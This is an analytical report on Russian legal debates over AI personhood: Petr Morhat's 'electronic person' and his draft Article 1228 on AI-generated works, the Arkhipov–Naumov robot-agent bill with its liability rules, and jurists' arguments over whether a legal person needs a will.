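# Petr Morhat's "electronic person" and how Russian jurists and lawmakers received it

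## What Morhat proposed

Petr Morhat is a judge of the Arbitration Court of the Moscow Region, a Russian state court that hears commercial disputes. In a 2017 book and a series of monographs and articles in 2018, he argued that Russian civil law should prepare for a new kind of legal person, the "electronic person", through which some artificial intelligence systems might hold rights and duties of their own. The idea predates his main publications. Two Russian lawyers, Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, wrote a bill on "robot-agents" for the investment firm Grishin Robotics in December 2016, and the European Parliament brought the phrase "electronic person" into use in February 2017. Morhat added a book-length treatment of the question as a problem of civil law and, in November 2018, draft amendments to the Civil Code, though these would not have given AI systems any rights.

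### Who counts as a person in Russian civil law

Legal personality (*pravosubyektnost*) is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name and to answer for them. Russian civil law has two main kinds of holder: human beings, and legal entities such as companies. The state and the municipalities also take part in civil dealings, largely under the rules for legal entities. A human being can hold rights from birth without understanding them, but gains the capacity to exercise them by their own acts later, in full at eighteen. An infant can therefore inherit a flat, although a parent has to sign the papers.

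A company can own property and owe money even though it has no body or mind. Article 48 of the Civil Code defines a legal entity as an organisation that has separate property, answers for its obligations with that property, can acquire rights and take on duties in its own name, and can sue and be sued. If a furniture company borrows ten million roubles and fails, the bank collects from the company's accounts and stock, but as a rule it cannot take the founders' homes. This arrangement requires an entry in a register, a separate pool of assets, and human officers whose signatures count as the company's. In one theory, the company is a legal fiction, something the law treats as existing for a practical purpose. If that theory is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a company is really a person. A jurist can only ask whether it is useful to treat it as one, and can ask the same about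 a computer program.

Some Russian jurists reason this way. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis (2018), in *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?*, hold that the concepts of civil law are elastic and that the choice of a model of personality will depend on current needs and practice. This is not a fringe view, since Gadis Gadzhiev is a judge of the Constitutional Court. But the comparison with companies is limited, because an AI system, unlike a company, has nobody to act for it or put money into it unless the law obliges somebody to do so. Tiutcheva (2022) compared AI with both individuals and legal entities and concluded that the personality of neither could serve in full as the basis for an electronic person's, which helps explain the appeal of a third category.

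### The European resolution

The category got its name from a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. The resolution did not change any country's law. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Another option, for the long run, was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of electronic persons, responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Vasilyev and Vasilyeva (2019), of Altai State University, point out in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Robotics*, a critical review of the resolution, that its drafters followed the precautionary principle on liability for harm.

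In the European text, the electronic person was mostly a way to compensate people injured by a machine when no human was plainly at fault. Morhat analysed Parliament's proposals in an article on the legal personality of the electronic person, and he extended the idea well beyond accidents.

### Morhat's books and his "AI unit"

Morhat (spelled Morkhat in some journals) holds the degree of candidate of law, roughly a PhD. Besides sitting as a judge, he has taught at the institute of advanced training of Kutafin Moscow State Law University. His first book on the subject was *Artificial Intelligence: A Legal View* (2017, 257 pages). In 2018 he published two short monographs, *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence Units* (113 pages) and *Intellectual Property Law and Artificial Intelligence* (121 pages). He also wrote a doctoral dissertation on AI personality, a bibliography of the field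 and a syllabus for a master's course.

The fullest contemporary account of the two monographs is a review by Valery Grebennikov, who headed a department at the Law Institute of the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia. Grebennikov (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Framework*, wrote that only Morhat had so far published books in Russia on AI and law. His praise is lavish and should be discounted a little. His complaints are more informative, and one of them is important later in this report. He also wrote that Morhat's academic adviser was Igor Ponkin, a lawyer who first trained as a military nuclear physicist. Ponkin was working on the same questions. Ponkin and Redkina (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence from the Point of View of Law*, offered their own definition of AI and discussed whether to grant an AI system "a certain legal personality", depending on where it operates.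 Morhat's work therefore belongs to a small circle of people who read one another's work. In *On the Issue of the Legal Definition of the Term "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), he cites another paper by Ponkin and Redkina and a 2017 article by Oleg Yastrebov on giving robots the status of electronic persons.

Morhat proposed making the "AI unit" a person, using that term for any system, object, device or agent that carries artificial intelligence. *Improvement of the Russian Legislation in Terms of Regulating the Legal Status* (2018), the November article that also contains his draft amendments, defines artificial intelligence as a wholly or partly autonomous, self-organising system of hardware and software. The system may be virtual or "cyber-physical" (joined to the physical world through sensors and moving parts), and it is not alive in the biological sense. Grebennikov had objected that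 the earlier definition did not stress the absence of biological life, and the November version states it explicitly.

Morhat then gives a demanding list of abilities that the system emulates. It recognises and generates images and languages, reasons and reflects. It regulates itself and keeps itself in a stable state. It gathers experience, learns from its own mistakes, makes creative decisions, proves theorems and writes tests for itself. The last ability, interacting with physical reality, applies only if someone has given the system that capacity. A program on a server can therefore be an AI unit, just as a robot can. The European discussion, by contrast, started from robots. Including software suits the problems Morhat cared about, since a program can compose a tune or draft a patent claim without a body.

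The definition is weak because it sets no threshold. Morhat presents the abilities as a set, and it is unclear whether a system that writes music but cannot keep itself in a stable state would qualify. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem for a court deciding who owns a song than for a scholar.

### Why autonomy matters, and what an electronic person would have

Morhat's central argument is that the growing autonomy of machines calls for legal reform. Existing law treats a machine as a tool and attributes whatever it does to a human being, whether the owner, operator, manufacturer or author. The more a system does by itself, the weaker those links become, and the rules that depend on them need review. According to the abstract of his electronic-person article, which the journal *Legal Studies* printed in *Contents of Issue № 04/2018* (2018), growing independence of AI robots would require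 a review of legal responsibility, taxation, accountability and reporting, intellectual property, and electronic commerce, including trading bots. His list also includes a regime for protecting the electronic person itself.

That last item implies that an electronic person would have interests of its own for the law to protect, and the tax item at least raises the possibility that it would owe something. But these are only headings for a reform programme, identifying the branches of law that would need work. They leave open whether an electronic person could own a bank account, where its money would come from, who would speak for it in court, and what would happen to its debts when somebody switched it off. Neither of Morhat's two articles in the Volgograd journal *Business. Education. Law*, from August and November 2018, contains a catalogue of rights and duties. In the November article,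 he lists who should answer for the acts of AI units, and on what grounds, among the questions that legal scholarship has not resolved.

Part of the vagueness is deliberate. In the August article, *The Concept of Hybrid Authorship* (2018), Morhat calls the legal personality of AI "multimodal", meaning that different models may apply depending on the situation and the system's purpose. On this approach, a trading bot might need some capacity to make contracts, while a program that draws pictures might need none. This is reasonable, since companies, charities and state bodies also have different powers. But "electronic person" then covers a range of possible statuses, and one cannot judge a given proposal until somebody specifies which status it means.

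Grebennikov pointed out in his review that Morhat puts forward no ideas about whether the Civil Code should contain rules on such personality or what those rules should provide. He called the lack of practical proposals a substantial defect, especially because Morhat had convinced his readers that reform was urgent. Five months after Grebennikov submitted the review in June 2018, Morhat published draft rules, but they were not about personality.

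### Authorship as the test case

Morhat worked out his ideas in most detail for intellectual property, where his argument from autonomy is strongest. Copyright presupposes an author. A composer who uses a program to tidy up a score is clearly its author, but a user who chooses only a tempo and a genre contributes very little to the score the program then writes. In August, Morhat maintained that there could already be works with no human close enough to the result to count as the author.

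Morhat sorts the answers into several models. The law could treat the AI unit as a tool, like a typewriter, and give the rights to a person or a company. It could treat the unit's output like an employee's work, with the rights going to the employer. It could recognise the unit as a full author. It could recognise no author and let the work fall into the public domain, which he calls "vanishing" authorship. Or it could adopt "hybrid authorship", in which the AI unit is a kind of co-author with a human.

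Morhat treats the hybrid model as a compromise, less radical than full machine authorship, but he also sees a flaw in it. Co-authors each hold rights and duties and can agree beforehand on how to divide the income, but such an agreement between a person and an AI unit makes little sense. (One might add that the unit could not own its share unless it already had the capacity to own property, so hybrid authorship presupposes much of the personality that it appears to avoid.) Morhat also reports the American legal writer Robert Yu's objection that some jurisdictions require each joint author to intend that the contributions merge into one whole, a test that a work made with an AI unit will probably fail.

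Morhat concludes that every model has merits and defects. Rather than choose one, he says a multimodal approach can draw on any of them as the case requires. He is much firmer that, given the state of the technology, there is no pressing need now or in the foreseeable future to recognise AI units as holders of copyright or patent rights.

### The draft of Article 1228

In the November article, Morhat turned this into legislative text, proposing two new points for Article 1228 of the Civil Code. That article sets the general rule on authorship for all results of intellectual activity, including inventions, pictures and books. The author is the citizen whose creative labour produced the result, and people who gave only technical, advisory, organisational or material help are not authors.

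Under point 5, the rights belong to a person who makes a substantial personal creative contribution and uses AI for technical or advisory help. This extends the article's existing logic by putting AI in the place of the assistant. Point 6 covers results that an AI system creates autonomously, which Morhat defines as without a substantial creative contribution by a human.

For example, someone types the single word "harbour" into an image generator that a company has built, and it produces a picture of a harbour at night. Point 6 applies here, assuming that one word is not a substantial creative contribution.

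If the company runs the generator itself, it owns the rights to the picture as the generator's producer. If it has licensed the generator to an advertising agency and the agency generates the picture, the agency owns the rights as licensee. A licensee may be an individual or a legal entity. In the remaining case, the producer offers the system under an open licence, which allows anyone to use it on published terms. The rights then go to the citizen whose personal creative contribution was essential as the basis for the result, and if there is no such citizen, the picture enters the public domain. Nobody made such a contribution to the harbour picture, so under an open licence anyone may use it.

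The generator receives nothing in any of these cases. It cannot own the picture, it is not a co-author, and nobody holds a share of the income for it.

The open-licence rule is the oddest part of the draft. Point 6 applies only where no human has made a substantial creative contribution, yet the rule requires finding a citizen whose creative contribution was of substantial importance. Perhaps Morhat meant someone who supplied the underlying idea but took no part in the execution. His August article includes such a person among the possible right-holders, but the draft does not make this clear. If no such person can exist once point 6 applies, every autonomous work made under an open licence is free for anyone to use.

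Much also depends on the word "substantial", which Morhat does not define in the draft. This may matter little to an ordinary paying user who holds the licence, since that user gets the rights either way, as creator under point 5 or as licensee under point 6. It matters when the user and the licensee are different people, as when a freelance designer works through a client's subscription. It also matters under an open licence, where it can decide whether a picture has a private owner at all.

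Morhat proposed a companion amendment to the federal law on information that would define "artificial intelligence". This definition is shorter than his scholarly one and also covers both virtual and cyber-physical systems. It still lists self-organisation and self-testing among the required abilities, so the producer of a simple image generator might well doubt that its product qualifies.

### "Two to three years"

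After these drafts, Morhat stated that no further legislative changes were needed in this area for at least the next two to three years, and he expressly included the legal personality of AI units. He made exceptions for smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and for responsibility for the military use of autonomous weapons with AI. He thought both required immediate changes to the law, but he had left them outside his theory.

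This fits poorly with the opening of the same article, which would lead a reader to expect him to propose an electronic person. He predicts in the abstract that thinking machines will be ambitious, hungry for power and smarter than their makers, and in the introduction he describes regulation as already hopelessly behind the technology.

The theory and the draft are still compatible if the case for personality is read as conditional. Morhat ties reform to the growth of autonomy, and in August he had judged that the systems of 2018 did not yet require AI units to hold intellectual property rights. The theory sets out what lawmakers should have ready, while the draft deals with the pictures and music that programs were already producing with no obvious owner. The draft also follows his multimodal approach, applying the tool model to most cases and vanishing authorship to the rest. It does not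 use the models in which the machine holds rights.

Still, the draft weakens the case for the electronic person more than Morhat acknowledges. He had argued most carefully about authorship that autonomy makes the old rules unworkable, yet he solved that problem in two paragraphs by naming a human or corporate owner. If legal personality is necessary anywhere, the stronger candidate is probably liability for harm, where a victim needs someone with money to sue and the person at fault may be impossible to identify. The European Parliament had floated the idea to address that problem, but the November article contains no draft rule on it.

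## The robot-agent bill of Arkhipov and Naumov

A draft rule on who pays for harm had existed for almost two years when Morhat published that article. In December 2016 Viktor Naumov, a partner at the international law firm Dentons, and Vladislav Arkhipov, counsel at the same firm, wrote a bill on robots for Grishin Robotics. The bill soon became known as "Grishin's law", after the company's founder, Dmitry Grishin, who had also co-founded the internet company Mail.Ru Group. *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* (Arkhipov and Naumov, 2017) contains the full bill and a commentary. It appeared in the proceedings of SPIIRAS, a computing institute in St Petersburg.

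Their article has 20 references, and none is to Morhat or to the European Parliament's resolution. They relied heavily for theory on American writers on robot law, such as Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin. Morhat did not engage with Arkhipov and Naumov in his November 2018 article either, although it too contains draft amendments to the Civil Code. It lists the Russian strategy papers and foreign initiatives that made the subject timely but omits the bill. Its three references are to two of Morhat's own books and to a work by Ponkin and Redkina.

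### How a robot becomes a robot-agent

The bill defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its own actions and assess their consequences from information about its surroundings, without full human control. Most robots would remain ordinary property. A new Article 138 would apply the general property rules to them, in nearly the same words the Civil Code uses for animals. It would also forbid anyone to give a civilian robot a function meant for hurting people.

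Under Article 127.1, a robot becomes a robot-agent in two steps. The manufacturer enters the model in a state register, and the owner of a particular machine then publicly declares that it has started to work in that status. Registration is voluntary and covers models, not individual machines. Until both steps are complete, the law attributes the robot's actions to its holder, meaning whoever lawfully uses it, such as the owner or a firm that leases it.

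This procedure supplies the threshold that Morhat's definition lacks. A court applying the bill would check the register and look for the declaration, without having to decide whether a machine reflects or learns from its mistakes. The result is somewhat arbitrary, since two identical machines could have different legal positions only because one owner had made the declaration.

A robot-agent receives roughly what Article 48 gives a company, including separate property and the capacity to act in its own name. Under Article 127.5, the robot's holder manages it by changing the settings of its program or database. The rules on a company's highest governing body, such as a shareholders' meeting, apply by analogy. Neither the owner nor the holder may alter the registered model. If either does, the robot must stop work until the register reflects the change.

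Article 127.6 limits robot-agents' capacity to kinds of activity that a state body has approved, and that body may add further limits within each kind. The Russian government would fill this role until parliament passed a separate law on robotics.

Article 127.7 lets the robot look after its own interests in everyday dealings, as far as its design allows, but every robot-agent must be able to alert a human to a legal conflict the robot cannot resolve. A customer can also trigger the alert, which suspends the legal relationship until an owner or holder, human or corporate, intervenes. A customer who triggers it without good reason must pay for the resulting losses. Only a human or corporate owner can represent the robot in court. This is awkward for leased robots, because the firm that operates the robot every day would have no right to represent it.

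Industry bodies could also write codes of conduct binding on the robot-agents themselves. Under Article 127.8, someone would bring a robot-agent into compliance by changing its software.

### An unpaid bill and an injured passer-by

Suppose a courier company owns and operates a delivery robot of a registered model. The company has made the public declaration and put 60,000 roubles at the robot's disposal. The robot rents storage space in its own name and runs up a debt of 100,000 roubles. It then knocks down a passer-by, who loses 300,000 roubles in wages and medical costs.

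The storage firm can collect 60,000 roubles. Article 127.1 makes the robot answer with its separate property, and Article 127.3 limits the liability of the owner and the holder to the property that they have handed over to the robot. The remaining 40,000 roubles are the storage firm's loss. Had the company never made the declaration, the rental would have counted as its own act and it would have owed the full 100,000. (The example leaves aside the value of the machine, because the bill does not settle whether the robot's creditors could seize the robot.)

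The result would also change if the robot had rented the space as the company's representative. Article 127.4 allows this, but the company must publicly declare the robot's authority and store an electronically signed record of it in the robot's information system. It must also let anyone about to contract with the robot see the extent of that authority. The company would then owe the debt under the ordinary rules of agency. Without the declaration and the signed record, the robot counts as acting for itself. The bill therefore seems to reward a company for neglecting these steps, since it then benefits from the cap.

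The passer-by is in a much better position than the storage firm. Article 127.3 makes the holder liable under Article 1079 where liability arises from the robot's nature as property, including liability for especially dangerous activity. Article 1079 already covers sources of heightened danger such as cars. The holder must pay without proof of fault unless it shows, for example, that the victim intended the harm or that an overwhelming outside event caused it. The courier company therefore owes the passer-by 300,000 roubles from its own assets, even though the storage firm has emptied the robot's account.

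This holds only if the robot qualifies as a source of heightened danger. Under a test the bill would add to Article 1079, a robot would qualify only if its design or settings make harm more likely because a human cannot fully control it. A fast robot on a crowded pavement would probably pass, but a slow, light one might not, and the victim's position would then be unclear. The victim would naturally turn to fault-based liability under the Code's general rules, but the company could point to the cap in Article 127.3, whose wording covers the robot's actions in general.

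The bill also closes an obvious way around the cap. The new text of Article 1079 does not apply when a robot-agent makes contracts in its own name, so the storage firm cannot demand its missing 40,000 roubles from the company by arguing that the robot is dangerous. Arkhipov and Naumov do not explain why they treated the two creditors so differently. A good argument for doing so is that the storage firm chose to deal with a robot and could have asked for a deposit, while the passer-by had no such choice.

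If the company proves that the liability arose from the actions of whoever developed, built or maintained the robot, that party is liable instead, regardless of fault. This defence applies to contracts as well as injuries, and the bill sets no cap on the developer's liability. A programming error that led the robot to rent too much space might therefore cost the developer more than it would have cost the owner.

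The other complication, which looks like a loophole, is that the bill allows one robot-agent to be the holder of another. If a dispatching robot held the delivery robot, the dispatching robot would be strictly liable to the passer-by. On a literal reading, the dispatching robot's owner would be liable only up to the value of the property handed over to that robot, and the bill sets no minimum. A company could therefore put a robot with almost no property between itself and the people its machines injure. A court might well refuse to accept this, but the text gives it little basis for doing so.

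### Why software was left out

Article 3 of the bill excludes computer programs, however autonomous, unless they belong to the information system of a separate device designed to act autonomously. A trading program on its own therefore could not be a robot-agent, although it could use the power to make contracts at least as well as a delivery robot could. Morhat's definition of an AI unit has no such limit, so it could include the image generator in the harbour example, which the bill would exclude.

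The exclusion is hard to justify given how the bill works. A physical body matters most when a machine injures somebody, and in that case the bill reverts to treating the robot as property. The bill's main innovation is to give robots a limited capacity to own assets and make contracts, which does not require a body.

Arkhipov and Naumov's reasons for wanting new law on robots help explain the choice. They thought robots were hardly different in principle from advanced computer-controlled machine tools, but those tools stay in factories, where legal rules and physical walls separate them from the public. They expected trouble when similar devices spread beyond factories, which is a concern about physical machines. They also knew the boundary between robots and AI agents might not last, and cited the view that it would fade as technology developed.

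### The authors' reasons and their doubts

Arkhipov and Naumov took their model from company law. When preparing the bill, they paid particular attention to the theory of the company as a legal fiction, which can in principle extend to a machine. They also cited Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, who counted the status of robots as "quasi-agents" among the main legal problems of robotics. In a 2016 Russian article, E. N. Iriskina and K. O. Belyakov had already discussed liability for harm done by a robot as a quasi-subject.

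The fiction theory shows that such a status is possible, but not that anybody needs one. Arkhipov and Naumov thought it quite likely that the question of robot personality was not yet so pressing in practice, though some parts of it might already have practical uses. They wanted to develop the theory before it was needed because, in their view, governments had been late in regulating cars, aircraft and the internet. They also left open whether it makes sense to give robot-agents a special, limited personality, which is the bill's central idea.

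Arkhipov and Naumov described the text as a starting point for discussion that was not meant for direct use in lawmaking in that form. They had deliberately limited it to a simplified set of Civil Code amendments. The full programme would begin with a state policy on robotics, followed by a general law, amendments to other codes and statutes, and finally changes to ministry regulations.

The bill would not have amended Article 153 of the Civil Code, which defines transactions as acts of citizens and legal entities. Someone who wanted to escape a contract with a robot-agent could therefore have argued that no transaction had taken place. The new chapter would presumably have prevailed as the more specific rule, but the bill should have addressed the point, since its main purpose was to let robots make contracts.

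An investor in robotics paid for the draft. Its cap on contract debts would have suited robot owners, but the industry would have been less happy with its strict liability for developers and manufacturers.

### Did the government plan to enact it?

Some press coverage wrongly presented the bill as official. Australasian Lawyer, a trade publication, reported that Dentons had helped a government draft regulations and that the Russian government aimed to enact them early the following year. The same report named Grishin Robotics as the client and gave the main purpose as starting a discussion, which is hard to reconcile with a government plan to legislate within months.

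The claim that enactment was imminent was almost certainly a mistake, because the people involved described the bill more modestly. In a September 2017 press release, Dentons (2017) called the document a concept for a bill, written for Grishin Robotics, that had started a debate. Arkhipov and Naumov wrote in their article that they were still revising the amendments and working on a separate robotics law. In November 2017 a representative of Grishin told the news outlet RBC that discussion of legislative initiatives was continuing.

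The bill never became law, but it did start the debate its authors wanted, at least among academics. The Math-Net.Ru database lists 24 papers that cite Arkhipov and Naumov. Russian policy, however, has moved in the opposite direction. *Legal Regulation of Legal Relations in the Field of Robotics* (2026) includes the refusal to give technologies legal personality among the foundations of the Russian model.

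### What Arkhipov and Naumov argued later

The two lawyers also discussed robot personality in a 2017 article in the journal *Zakon* on will and legal personality. Amelin, Channov and colleagues report in *Transformation of Legal Personality* (2022) that Arkhipov and Naumov treated emotions as an indispensable sign of personality in anything capable of autonomous action. By emotions they meant "the ability to experience interdependent and mutually determined rights and obligations". On this view, a robot would have to experience itself as bound and somebody else as entitled, rather than merely follow a rule.

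No delivery robot of 2017 came close to meeting that requirement. The requirement is compatible with the bill if the robot-agent is strictly a legal fiction, though the two seem to conflict. A company has no emotions either, but the law lets it own a warehouse because people run it and represent it. Under the bill, a human or a company likewise runs every robot and represents it in court. Amelin and colleagues also cite the *Zakon* article among works that would hold the robot itself liable for harm, so the article evidently still allowed for some legal status for machines.

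Naumov's next project avoided the question. In early 2017 he and his Dentons colleague Andrey Neznamov started Robopravo, a research centre on the regulation of robots and AI, which wrote a model international convention. According to DroneLife, a drone news site, the convention had 42 rules and drew on the Asilomar principles for AI and a European charter on robotics. In *The Last Law of Robotics*, Anna Balashova of RBC (2017) summarised several of the rules. Robots would keep a "black box" record of their actions. Those that came into physical contact with people and were not under direct human control would need an emergency stop button, and military robots would have built-in limits that nobody could alter.

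All of these are safety rules, and a robot can obey them without being a legal person. A Robopravo representative told Balashova that Grishin's amendments had prompted the convention, but that the two texts hardly overlapped in meaning. The centre sent the convention to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, where a committee planned to consider it in the first half of 2018. Neznamov said in *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, an interview with the regional newspaper Realnoe Vremya, that he did not expect the United Nations to accept the convention unchanged.

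Naumov also wrote about Morhat's favourite subject, works made by AI or with its help. *On the Legal Status of the "Creativity" of Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov and Tytiuk, 2018) compares several ways of protecting such works.

The clearest later statement on liability is *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university. Naumov was the first named of its four lead authors, so it may not reflect his own view throughout. He and his colleagues left legal personality for AI open in theory. They wrote that an AI system with its own will and interests should count as an independent subject of liability, and that one without them could be regarded as an agent. If the law did recognise AI as a subject, the system's creator and owner could still be secondarily liable.

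For the time being, however, they wanted "traditional" subjects of law to answer for harm. The main burden would fall on whoever carries the risk of operating the system or benefits directly from its use. Compulsory insurance would cover high-risk uses, and a compensation fund would help victims whose claims fail for other reasons. They thought it inadvisable at that stage to give AI legal personality in criminal law.

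Naumov and colleagues held that a high degree of autonomy is no ground for reducing the liability of developers and manufacturers. This principle conflicts directly with Morhat's argument from autonomy, although the chapter on liability does not mention him. Liability should instead depend on control, so a developer who keeps more control than the user should bear more of the liability. If nobody can access the system's operating data, the court should resolve the doubt in the victim's favour. These rules would help the injured passer-by without granting the robot legal personhood.

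They had more difficulty with contracts. They saw a risk that the wording of Article 153 would lead courts not to recognise a deal between two AI systems. Judges already disagreed about much simpler software. In 2019 two district courts in Volgograd heard similar cases about goods that a seller's system had offered at a mistaken price, such as one rouble. One court found no contract, because the seller had never willed that price. The other presumed the seller's will and upheld the sale.

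The bill would have dealt with such cases by making the machine a party to the contract. In 2021 Naumov and colleagues looked instead to American model laws, under which an "electronic agent" is simply a program or other automated means that acts without human intervention. For a program that stays within a set algorithm, they argued that the human will lies in choosing the algorithm and deciding to use it. They recognised that this reasoning is harder to apply to a system that teaches itself and goes beyond what its makers built in.

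## Jurists for limited status and jurists against any

Naumov and colleagues still looked for a human will behind a program's contracts. Other Russian jurists disagree about whether a legal person needs a will. Some hold that lawmakers may treat anything as a person if doing so is useful. Others think it is a mistake to recognize a legal person with no will of its own, and that doing so benefits whoever would otherwise have to pay.

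### Who argues with Morhat

Of four works that set out the main positions, only one criticises Morhat by name. In *The Institution of Legal Responsibility in the Context of the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a dissertation at St Petersburg State University, Elena Fedoruk (2024) calls his study comprehensive and his conclusions contentious, though interesting. She reports his definition of AI, his "AI unit" and his point that the law has extended personality to corporations. She writes that concepts like the "AI unit" are doomed to remain private theories, and asks whether jurists need "units" and "quasi-" categories at all. Her detailed criticism covers everyone who infers personality from autonomy, including Morhat, but she does not address his argument step by step.

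Fedoruk's supervisor was Vladislav Arkhipov, co-author of the robot-agent bill. She describes the bill as a deliberately provocative hypothesis, but also as partly conciliatory because it treats some robots as property and others as subjects of law. She herself rejects treating any robot as a subject of law.

Irina Filipova and Vadim Koroteev (2023), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, cite Morhat four times and never dispute him. They adopt his definition of the electronic person as a technical and legal image, partly a fiction modelled on the company, whose personality varies with the system's purpose and abilities. They also cite him for the point that legally significant decisions should rest on a person's own moral choice, which they use to argue against giving AI the status of a human being.

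Gadzhiev and Voynikanis do not mention Morhat, and neither does Gennady Uvarkin, the head of a Moscow law firm, in *Autonomy of the Person and Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Their arguments bear on his proposal but are not replies to it. Four works are too few to show how widely Russian jurists cite or dispute him.

### Does a legal person need a will?

Uvarkin gives the fullest argument that it does. He grants that AI already exceeds humans in computing and analysis, but he does not think that solving problems makes anyone a subject of law. A subject must act on intentions it has formed itself, in pursuit of its own interests. He takes this idea of autonomy mainly from Kant, for whom an autonomous will gives itself its law. Much of existing law depends on it. Rules on duress, deception, guardianship and criminal guilt all concern how far a decision was the person's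 own, so they cannot apply to an entity that makes no decisions of its own.

Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense, to mean that a machine can work without outside control once somebody has switched it on. Uvarkin's example is a pair of Facebook chatbots that negotiated with each other in 2017 and developed their own language. They improved their tactics, but their developers had set the task, and he suggests that refusing it would have shown autonomy in his sense. He makes a similar point about trading robots, which choose when to buy or sell but follow a strategy that somebody built into them. A human can switch such a robot off or insist on approving each trade.

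Refusal is a poor test, however, because chatbots now decline requests every day. Uvarkin could fairly answer that their developers trained them to, but then refusal proves nothing either way. He would need to show whether the aims are the system's own, and he offers no test for that. He also dismisses too quickly the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky's view that free will is an illusion. He asserts, without arguing the point against Sapolsky, that biology may explain simple behaviour but obviously cannot explain creative impulses, self-sacrifice or the choice of how to spend an evening.

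Fedoruk draws the same line between technical and legal autonomy with more everyday examples. A cat's drinking fountain and a vending machine are both autonomous, and a delivery robot may cross the road on a green light as if it understood the signal, but nobody concludes that these things need rights. In her view, jurists who argue from autonomy to legal personality substitute a technical property for a legal category.

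This is a serious objection to Morhat, whose case starts from the growing independence of machines, because it shows that independence is not enough for legal personality. It does not refute his more modest claim that independence strains rules that attribute everything a machine does to a human.

Fedoruk then goes too far. She defines autonomy in its deepest sense as the ability to survive unaided in nature, and concludes that nothing that depends on electricity can have it. But a patient on a ventilator also depends on electricity and is still a person in law.

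On the other side, Gadzhiev and Voynikanis argue that the legal concept of a person never described human beings. The Latin *persona* meant a theatrical mask, and Roman jurists wrote of wearing or bearing a *persona*, but never of being one. On their account, European law came to equate the mask with its wearer only in the nineteenth century.

They support the history with examples of legal persons that have no mind:

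- an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, which the German jurist Bernhard Windscheid thought could hold rights and duties;
- Hindu idols, which can sue in Indian courts through a human guardian;
- the Sikh scripture Guru Granth Sahib, which India's Supreme Court recognised as a legal person in 2000;
- ships, which some countries treated as legal persons in the early twentieth century.

Under Hindu law, an ascetic who renounces the world ceases to be a subject of civil rights, although his mind and will are intact.

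Filipova and Koroteev add human examples, drawing on the legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White. The law restricts what children can do even though they are fully conscious, and an adult in a coma keeps full legal personality despite showing no consciousness. Filipova and Koroteev warn that if lawmakers made consciousness the test, the state could arbitrarily strip citizens of their status.

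Fedoruk answers that people who cannot act for themselves have responsible representatives, and that the legal system starts from a free subject who can bear duties. This explains the legal status of the child and the patient, but not that of the idol. She concedes that a legislature can technically give rights to anyone it likes, but argues that giving them to a tool makes no sense.

The concession means that a legal person does not technically need a will, but it leaves open what purpose a legal person without one serves. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis quote an explanation from the American jurist Bryant Smith, who wrote in 1928 that making a ship a person was a way to control its owner and other people, since it would hardly change the ship's behaviour. The critics could accept this explanation because it puts the focus back on human conduct, even when the nominal person is an object.

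The dispute extends to Russia's Constitutional Court. Its chairman, Valery Zorkin, told a legal forum in St Petersburg in 2024 that doctrine had always connected the legal person with will and interest, and that AI could not be a subject without them. Uvarkin relies on this statement. Gadzhiev was a judge on the same court when he and Voynikanis argued for the mask. But in another 2018 article, which Fedoruk quotes, he said that robot-agents might become quasi-subjects once they had consciousness and will in the legal rather than the psychological sense. The two judges may therefore disagree less than they seem to, depending on who defines "will".

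### A claim that the mathematics has overtaken

One of Uvarkin's supporting claims is wrong. He writes that the most important difference between AI and humans is probably that AI cannot create a new result that does not follow from its training.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. A system limited to repeating known results could hardly have improved on a method that mathematicians had studied for more than half a century.

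Uvarkin could defend the claim by saying that whatever a trained system produces "follows from" its training, but the claim would then no longer separate machines from people, because a mathematician's theorems follow from an education in the same loose sense. He submitted the article in December 2024, before this result, although the journal did not accept it until January 2026. The new way of multiplying also does not settle his narrower claim about art, that language models cannot found a new movement as Malevich did with *Black Square*.

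His main argument does not depend on either claim, since a system may improve on a famous method and still have worked on the problem only because somebody told it to.

### Whose will does a company have?

The company is the obvious precedent for a legal person with no mind. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis point out that Russian law has already stretched the category to cover peasant farms, Cossack societies and state corporations. They suggest that, if the need arises, lawmakers could add robots as a special kind of legal entity or apply the rules on legal entities to them by analogy, as the Civil Code already does for the state. Under the second option, robots would be quasi-subjects, which the law treats as if they were persons.

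Uvarkin thinks the precedent proves the opposite. Under Article 53 of the Civil Code, a company acquires rights and takes on duties through its organs, such as a director or a shareholders' meeting. However complicated the procedure, the decision always comes from human beings. On this view, a company is a way of organising human wills, so it is no exception to the rule that a person must have a will.

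Filipova and Koroteev largely agree, although they favour a limited status for AI. They like the company model because it makes legal status depend on an entry in a register rather than on arguments about consciousness. But they reject a complete analogy, since an AI system has no organisational structure and can make decisions after its creation without human involvement.

The objection is stronger against the electronic person than against the robot-agent bill, in which a holder manages the machine. Filipova and Koroteev, citing Morhat, write that somebody would control and manage the electronic person separately from its developer, owner or operator, but they do not explain who.

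Uvarkin's stronger objection to the bill is that companies already exist to set property apart and to answer for debts with it, so he sees no need for another legal fiction. The courier company in the earlier example could put its robot and 60,000 roubles into a subsidiary. The storage firm would face much the same limit on what it could recover, and it would have an ordinary company to sue. Robot-agent status might still be cheaper than a subsidiary for every machine, which could matter to a firm with ten thousand robots, but that is a modest reason to create a new kind of legal person. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis, following the American judge Richard Posner, say lawmakers should weigh such costs and benefits, but they do not attempt the calculation.

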